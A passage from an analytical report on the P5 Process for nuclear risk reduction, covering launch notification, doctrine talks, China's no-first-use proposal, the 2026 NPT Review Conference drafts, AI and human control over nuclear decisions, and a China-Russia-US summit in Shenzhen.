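The 1988 agreement is separate from New START and did not expire with it in February 2026. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States stopped sending the treaty's daily notices but said it would keep announcing ballistic missile launches and major strategic exercises. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia also promised to keep exchanging launch notices. Those promises date from 2023, and the agreement's survival does not prove that both sides still send every notice. The China-Russia agreement also remains in place, and China cited it as a confidence-building measure in November 2025.

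In June 2023 the United States proposed extending launch notification to all P5 states. Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, described the existing agreements as "limited and piecemeal" and called a formal P5 system "simply common sense". He hoped it would build momentum for further steps, including crisis channels among the capitals and commitments to be transparent about doctrine and budgets.

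Sullivan's proposed five-way system would have strengthened the Hague Code's voluntary commitments, but its main effect would have been to include China. Of the ten pairs among the five states, the Code covers the six that don't involve China, and the China-Russia agreement covers a seventh. The remaining three are China with France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Sullivan complained in the same speech that China had declined to provide launch notifications.

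China did give notice before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific on 25 September 2024, its first such test there in more than four decades. China wrote in its 2025 arms control white paper that it had informed "relevant countries" in advance, but it didn't name them. The Pentagon confirmed receiving some notice and asked for a regular arrangement.

A voluntary notice may have been as useful as an obligatory one to officers watching that one launch. But an unannounced launch is a much clearer warning sign when a state has promised to announce every launch than when it announces them only by choice. China may also have practical reasons to prefer voluntary notices. It usually tests long-range missiles within its own territory, and a rule modelled on the 1988 agreement would require it to disclose times and impact areas that it now keeps to itself.

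### What happens in the doctrine talks

The working group's other subject, nuclear doctrine, is easier to schedule because no state has to accept a new obligation. Delegations give formal presentations on their declared policies. In its notice of the December 2024 meeting, China reported that the participants agreed the discussion was timely and would help avoid miscalculation. Russia had revised its doctrine about two weeks before the meeting.

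Shah considers the exchanges useful for basic familiarity but "largely static", because presentations do not test how other governments interpret a policy. *On the outcomes of the Second Session of the Preparatory Committee* (2024), from the Moscow think tank PIR Center, similarly found that the discussion had not become substantive while Russia was reviewing its doctrine and the United States was likely to respond. Agreement between a British and a Russian source is better evidence than either side's press notices, though neither source offers a record of the sessions.

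Shah's main proposal is for each state to present its reading of another's doctrine and of the forces behind it. A US official might explain, for example, how Washington reconciles China's pledge of no first use with its new missile silos. Chinese officials would then say where that interpretation was right or wrong. This would address the growing gap between what states declare and the forces they build, which Shah considers a primary cause of uncertainty.

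He also suggests scenario walk-throughs, in which each state describes in general terms how its doctrine would apply at successive stages of an imaginary crisis. The five could commission outside experts to run table-top exercises and report on the most dangerous ambiguities. As an easy first step, each state would provide official translations of its main doctrinal documents in all the group's working languages.

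These formats would require different degrees of disclosure. A translation only repeats what a government has already published. In an interpretation exercise, an official can decline to correct a mistaken reading if the correction would reveal too much. A walk-through would make it harder to maintain the ambiguity that the five defended in December 2021, because participants would naturally ask at each stage whether the state would use a nuclear weapon. Governments that depend on uncertainty would probably answer by repeating their published doctrines, and the exercise might be as static as the presentations.

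Experts at an unofficial meeting saw different gaps in the talks. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts' Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023) records suggestions that the working group should also cover missile defence, hypersonic missiles, activities at nuclear test sites and the sharing of nuclear weapons with allies. Several of these topics are central to China's and Russia's arguments against the measures Western governments prefer.

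### Why China and Russia resist new measures

Risk reduction efforts have mostly aimed to prevent misperception and miscommunication, according to *Reimagining Risk Reduction* (2025), a study by the Vienna research centre VCDNP. China and Russia argue that the greater danger comes from US policies they already understand. If they are right, better hotlines would do little to reduce that danger.

China gave its fullest explanation in Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on Nuclear Risk Reduction submitted by China* (2023). It argues that the five differ so much in their forces, policies and security environments that no measure suits them all. Prevention should come before crisis management, and cooperation should be voluntary and proceed by consensus. China then lists what it would discuss, including:

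- no first use, de-targeting and lower alert levels
- an end to nuclear sharing and the withdrawal of nuclear weapons from other countries
- an end to global missile defence systems
- a treaty on arms control in outer space

Most of these would require more of the United States than of China.

Shen (2024), in *Remarks by Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Side Event "Nuclear Risk Reduction"*, was blunter about the "guardrails" that US officials wanted, saying that China did not deny their importance but opposed "creating crises" and then asking for guardrails to manage them. A state with fewer weapons might also reasonably fear that reliable crisis management would make a stronger rival more willing to take risks near its coast. This reasoning cannot fully explain China's position, because a launch notice does not stop anyone from addressing the causes of a crisis, and China already exchanges notices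 with Russia. China's white paper also lists rapid response among the capabilities it is improving, which is in tension with its call for lower alert levels.

Russia objects to treating risk reduction as a separate issue. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) rejected universal transparency measures developed outside negotiations on specific arms control agreements. It called US proposals for strategic risk reduction unfair and said that strategic dialogue with the West was "pointless" until Washington and NATO abandoned their hostile policies. It also interpreted the leaders' joint statement of January 2022 as obliging the Western states to avoid military confrontation and acknowledge Russia's security interests. In January 2024, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov had ruled out additional risk reduction measures while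 Washington was waging what he called a "hybrid war" against Russia.

Sullivan replied that stability had rested for decades on separating nuclear dangers from other disputes. The United States offered to talk with Russia and China without first resolving its other differences with them. Russia rejected the offer in December 2023, and Pranay Vaddi, a White House arms control official, accused it of not even attempting the good-faith negotiations that Article VI requires. China held nuclear talks with the United States in November 2023 but declined to schedule a second round, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. China suspended the talks in July 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan.

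In practice, Russia separates some nuclear matters from the wider conflict. It kept its promise to give notice of launches while refusing new measures, probably because an accidental war would be as disastrous for Russia as for anyone else and giving notice takes little effort. This gives Western governments a reason to protect existing arrangements even when new ones cannot be agreed. In his 2026 essay, Countryman also complains that China presents its participation in the P5 Process as an adequate substitute for direct talks with Washington. Ford had feared something like this in 2019.

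### The no-first-use proposal

China's preferred measure is a treaty in which the five promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. It sent the other four a draft in January 1994 and exchanged no-first-use pledges with Russia that year. In July 2024 it tried again with the Foreign Ministry's *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024), which sets out elements for a treaty and offers a political statement as an alternative. The ban would apply "at any time and under any circumstances". The treaty would have no end date and allow no reservations, but a party could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The proposed elements do not cover verification.

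A government that expects a nuclear attack may be tempted to strike before it loses its weapons. The case for the treaty is that this temptation weakens if both sides trust that neither will strike first. Tianjiao Jiang, the Chinese contributor to Dall'Arche and colleagues, adds that states could then adjust their forces and simplify their command systems, which would lower the risk of accidental use.

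Rivals might not believe a promise of no first use, because a government could break it in minutes, so they would judge it by the forces behind it. Sullivan said in 2023 that China was on course to have as many as 1,500 warheads by 2035. A larger arsenal is compatible with no first use, since a state may want more weapons to be sure some survive an attack, and China gives roughly this reason. But a larger arsenal also gives China more options if it decides to abandon the policy.

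Alliances are the other obstacle. Under the Chinese text, the United States could not answer a conventional Chinese attack on Japan with nuclear weapons, and NATO's three nuclear powers could not threaten nuclear use to deter a conventional Russian invasion of an ally. The Biden administration considered no first use in its 2022 review of nuclear policy and rejected it as too risky because, it said, rivals had non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage. As a candidate, Biden had supported a related pledge that the sole purpose of US nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack, but he did not adopt it as president. China replies that US allies present themselves as champions of disarmament while obstructing a no-first-use policy, and that they should stop obstructing it.

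The two sides also disagree about who is avoiding talks. China says it is ready for in-depth discussion among the five, but Countryman wrote in March 2025 that China had circulated its paper without engaging the others on the substance. Jiang blames states that use doubts about China's sincerity as a pretext for refusing to talk. He suggests that if they continue, China could take a treaty to the UN General Assembly, where he expects broad support from non-nuclear-weapon states.

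## The British and French chairs, the 2026 Review Conference and the three-power talks

The United Kingdom took over the chair from China in September 2025 and convened two meetings that year, the second in December. Its national report to the Review Conference, excerpted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists exchanges on nuclear doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk and "practical steps that could reduce risk". The UK did not name those steps in the report or record agreement on any.

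Shah, in the collection by Dall'Arche and colleagues, gives a little more detail. The UK was cautious about widening the agenda or inviting more senior officials because Western governments refused to do business as usual with Russia. Most of the discussion of risk was about its causes, on which the five are unlikely to agree because they see such different threats. But in the months before April 2026, Russia and China became willing to discuss specific tools, though they still resisted adopting new ones. That is a modest change from January 2024, when Lavrov ruled out additional measures altogether.

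In March 2026 Countryman wrote for the European Leadership Network that the recent consultations had produced "virtually no visible accomplishments", and that neither China nor the UK had been ambitious enough as chair to reverse the decline. Maitre had argued for patience in a commentary for the same network in February. She accepted that the five were unlikely to adopt any measures soon, but thought that keeping the group together and talking was itself a confidence-building measure, and that discussing proposals now might make governments readier to adopt them later.

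Countryman is right about visible results, and Maitre does not really dispute this. Her claim about confidence is hard to check while the talks stay confidential. Still, the meetings took few resources and kept Russian and Western nuclear officials in contact.

### The US plan to use the P5 Process for arms control

The expiry of New START gave the P5 Process a possible new role. Donald Trump had rejected Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits while the two governments worked out a new framework, according to Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called instead for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. At a congressional hearing on 25 March, members asked Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, whether Washington had sought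 direct talks with Moscow or Beijing. According to Countryman, DiNanno could say only that the United States planned to engage through the P5 Process.

Shah objects that a consultative forum cannot fill the gap left by a treaty, and that treating it as a negotiating venue would create expectations it cannot meet and could damage the practical work it can do. Countryman considers the forum an appropriate place to discuss how a multilateral negotiation might be structured, which is a smaller task than negotiating and probably compatible with Shah's view. He notes, however, that Washington had offered no detailed proposal, and that China, France and the UK were reluctant to join negotiations before Russia and the United States made further cuts.

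The British government was more accommodating than Shah. In *This Treaty has been a truly vital pillar of international peace*, the British statement to the Review Conference on 27 April, Doughty strongly supported the US proposal for multilateral talks on strategic stability. Two days later Sun Xiaobo, China's director-general for disarmament, dismissed the proposal as an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibilities onto others. He said China "has no interest in" such attempts, according to the Arms Control Association.

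### The 2026 Review Conference

The conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May, soon after a US-Israeli war against Iran that included strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities. The five usually issue a joint statement before a Review Conference, but they appear not to have done so this time. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, circulated a draft of the final document unusually early and revised it four times.

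The last dispute was over a paragraph on compliance with nuclear safeguards, which the United States insisted on including. It ended with the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected it and objected that Viet had dropped earlier language on the attacks against its facilities. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) explains that Viet could either table the draft and force an objector to block it in public, or withhold it and spare everyone the embarrassment. He withheld it, so the conference became the third in a row to end without a final document.

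Elbahtimy thinks that unresolved differences besides those involving Iran could also have blocked the draft, and that by the last day many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether it passed. The changes to the passages on risk reduction help explain why. The table draws on the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) and on Elbahtimy's comparison of earlier drafts in *One Day To Go* (2026).

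| Draft | Risk reduction | Human control and new technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Second revision | The five should agree on measures needed to prevent nuclear war, including the lowest feasible alert levels and agreements on notification and data exchange | Human control over nuclear weapons at all times; steps to limit risks from AI |
| Third revision, 21 May | The five should "explore voluntary measures" | Discussion of the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies |
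| Final draft, 22 May | Dialogue, crisis communications, contacts between militaries and voluntary measures | The same general discussion |

The third revision also included a reminder that there are "no one-size-fits-all measures". China had argued much the same in its 2023 working paper. The wording would have given any of the five states a reason to decline a particular step.

Viet cut the disarmament section more heavily. By the final draft he had removed references to no first use, a successor to New START and a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons, along with criticism of states expanding their arsenals. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) says the five "methodically forced the removal" of passages committing them to disarmament negotiations. Kimball runs the Arms Control Association and is a long-standing critic of all five governments. But Rauf,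 a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, similarly concluded in *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) that the five had together kept new disarmament commitments out of the text.

Nikolai Sokov, the Russian contributor to Dall'Arche and colleagues, had predicted that the five would not present a united front, but according to these accounts they united to limit their own obligations. The episode also supports the worry that risk reduction is a substitute for disarmament. The UN found that the final draft emphasized dialogue and risk reduction more than the first draft did, while its disarmament language was weaker.

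Changes to the draft also weakened accountability to non-nuclear-weapon states. The third revision would have given each of the five nuclear-weapon states a session at every Review Conference to answer questions about its national report, with the UN collecting questions in advance. In the final draft, the sessions became private, applied only to the next review cycle and no longer had to be interactive. The United States then proposed adopting the section on the review process as a separate decision. France and Japan supported this, but Russia and China did not want to split the draft, and the proposal failed.

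### The two commitments France reported

France took a more positive view of the outcome. In *Concluding remarks*, the French closing statement of 22 May, Lazar-Sury (2026) said that the five had expressed "a clear commitment" to launching "a substantive dialogue to build confidence and reduce strategic risks" and to examining risk reduction measures that could contribute directly to disarmament.

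Lazar-Sury did not say where the five had made these commitments. The closest match is Viet's final draft, which called on the five to hold a "constructive dialogue" that would "enhance confidence and reduce strategic risks", and noted that this could help progress towards disarmament. Its references to voluntary measures resemble the second commitment she listed. If the draft is her source, the commitments have no formal standing, since Viet never put it forward for adoption. Even if adopted, it would have recorded a request by the whole conference, which is weaker than a pledge by the five.

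The draft may still have some political weight. The US delegate said his government had been prepared to join a consensus on it, and Lazar-Sury called it a very good basis for one. British Pugwash (2026), part of an international movement of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, reports in its summary of a parliamentary forum that the UK was ready to support it. Russia regretted that Viet had not tabled it and described it as a serious compromise. China regretted the lack of consensus but was less explicit about the text. A French chair could fairly remind the others of what they had been willing to accept, but each had been judging a whole package and could say that its consent lapsed when the package was not adopted.

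### France's agenda and the October meeting

France set out its plans before it took the chair that summer. In the French government's *Statement by the Minister* (2026), delivered on the first day of the Review Conference, the foreign minister promised to support:

- measures to reduce strategic risks
- a halt to making fissile material for weapons
- bringing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) into force
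- discussions on strategic stability, leading eventually to a new security framework
- greater transparency about national reports

France set the condition that the stability talks must take place "on an equitable basis", because France and the UK have far smaller arsenals than some of the others. Lazar-Sury (2026) added in *Pillar I* on 1 May that work on risk reduction should also involve non-nuclear-weapon states.

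Like China's 2023 list, the French agenda would require more of other governments than of the one proposing it. France has already dismantled its plants for making weapons material and ratified the CTBT. China has not declared a moratorium on producing such material. China and the United States have not ratified the CTBT, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. France was meanwhile strengthening its own arsenal, and the agenda would not prevent it from doing so.

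France, the UK and the United States jointly made the most specific proposal, encouraging all five states to begin multilateral talks on strategic stability and adopt concrete risk reduction measures. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) quotes a passage that gives two examples: a system for notifying launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, and confidence-building on the monitoring of nuclear tests. The first essentially revives the launch notification system Sullivan proposed in 2023.

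Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) dates this joint statement to 1 May, but the Arms Control Association's report on the conference dates it to 21 May. The earlier date may come from Lazar-Sury's national statement of 1 May, which had already called for voluntary measures to strengthen test verification.

The monitoring proposal addresses the difficulty of detecting very small nuclear explosions from a distance. The CTBT, signed in 1996 but not yet in force, prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, a rule known as the zero-yield standard. The United States alleges that China carried out a nuclear explosion in June 2020 with a yield equivalent to about 10 tons of conventional explosive, roughly 1/1,500 of the Hiroshima bomb. China denies it. If the five could improve detection at such low yields, they would have better evidence for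 settling such accusations and less reason to resume testing because they suspected a rival of doing so. The work might involve reciprocal visits to test sites, though the proposal does not require them.

Officials from the five states met in New York in the week of 5 October, during the annual session of the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. None of the governments announced the meeting. Diplomats told Arms Control Today anonymously that it was meant to improve the five states' understanding of one another's doctrines and postures. No government had described the discussion or any outcome by the time the magazine published its November issue, so it is unclear how much of the French agenda the meeting covered.

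Washington had complicated that agenda in the same week. On 8 October Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, repeated the accusation against China at a public event and argued that the CTBT's monitoring system could not verify the zero-yield standard. The US mission advertised the event by calling the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Several diplomats found Yeaw's presentation confrontational. China seems unlikely to agree to help enforce a standard that the United States called unverifiable.

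Chinese and US officials had nonetheless been talking quietly about testing and China's nuclear build-up. CNN reported that China had proposed reciprocal visits to weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied this to Arms Control Today. These contacts are some evidence against Countryman's complaint that China uses the P5 Process to avoid direct talks with Washington.

### AI as a proposed agenda item

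Shah's most ambitious suggestion for the British chair concerned artificial intelligence. Armed forces already use AI to process intelligence and support decisions, and he identifies three ways this could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous. It can shorten the time leaders have to decide, because events and the other side's responses may move faster. It can make officials doubt whether information is authentic, including messages sent over crisis channels. And it can create pressure to automate tasks that people would otherwise check.

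Doubts about authenticity are directly relevant to the working group's existing agenda. A hotline helps only if the recipient believes the message came from the other government. Convincing forgeries could lead officials to act on a false message or waste time questioning a real one. Methods for authenticating messages would reduce both dangers, and the five states could discuss these methods without revealing much about their nuclear plans. Shah argues that many of the necessary technical tools already exist and that governments can adopt them without waiting for broad political agreement.

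France, the UK and the United States made public pledges about human control in 2022, and China did so in its November 2024 agreement with the United States. Russia appears to have made no comparable pledge. The three Western states pledged to keep humans in control of actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use, while the agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping covers only the decision itself. Under the narrower wording, a president could make the final choice based on a software-generated warning that nobody had time to examine.

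Shah wants the five to include technologists in their delegations and to pursue the subject through the next review cycle, perhaps in a dedicated working group. They would develop a common understanding of how AI affects crises, then agree on minimum standards, including for meaningful human control. British Pugwash (2026) recorded a similar suggestion, made at a parliamentary forum in March, that the UK take up AI and human control over nuclear operations.

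The Review Conference could have given this work a mandate. Early drafts referred to human control, the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces, and interference with command systems. Viet removed these references and kept only the general line on emerging technologies. Rauf says Russia alone opposed the language on AI in nuclear command and control. No other account confirms this, but it would be consistent with Russia's absence from the earlier pledges. If he is right, a joint declaration by all five will be difficult, and technical exchanges on authentication may be a better place to start.

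### The Shenzhen summit

On 19 November 2026 Xi, Putin and Trump met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Their joint declaration, published in full as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, petroleum supplies and the International Criminal Court. The leaders used the fourth to repeat the Reagan-Gorbachev sentence about nuclear war and promise a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

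They did not say when the dialogue would begin, who would take part or what it would cover, and they did not mention France, the UK or the P5 Process. In March, Countryman had suspected that the five could no longer agree even to repeat the sentence about nuclear war without each adding explanations. Three of them now repeated it without explanations, but left out the disarmament language that had accompanied it in January 2022.

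Kimball criticized that omission in his December editorial for Arms Control Today. He called the declaration "useful but woefully insufficient" and pointed out that the three countries already had a forum for discussing nuclear risks, the P5 Process, which had produced no tangible results on arms control. He wanted all five members to freeze the size of their nuclear forces, and Russia and the United States to resume sustained talks on a successor to New START.

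The three-power talks allow a more hopeful reading. The P5 Process has never met at the level of heads of state, and experts in the working group have lacked political instructions to go beyond description. The three presidents can give such instructions. Their agreement also came after China suspended nuclear talks with Washington in 2024 and Russia dismissed strategic dialogue with the West as pointless. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual position that Russia and the United States must make deep cuts before it will engage in arms control.

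That omission may not mean much. Trump told Fox News the same morning that when he asked China to stop building weapons, it asked whether he would cut 2,000 of his own. China may therefore have kept its condition in private while leaving it out of a speech for a summit it was hosting. A dialogue on risk would not necessarily have to resolve the dispute over cuts, because launch notices and crisis lines do not depend on the size of arsenals.

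A group of three is also easier to manage. It has three pairs of governments instead of the P5's ten, and each pair already has a direct line between its leaders. Russia has launch notification agreements with both China and the United States, but those two have none with each other. An agreement between them would be a useful early test of the dialogue, since Washington has sought one for years and it would require no arms cuts.

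Three-power talks would leave Britain and France without a direct say in discussions that could affect nuclear risks in Europe. The talks also would not create a leaders' hotline between China and either country, and none is publicly known to exist. On the other hand, Britain and France might be relieved to avoid pressure to limit their smaller arsenals. Much depends on whether China, Russia and the United States use their talks to supplement the P5 Process or begin to neglect it. Ford's preference for three-way arms control in 2019 might have suggested they would neglect it.

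The three governments do not appear to have announced a date or delegations for the talks. Kimball wrote in the December editorial that the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China in any format.
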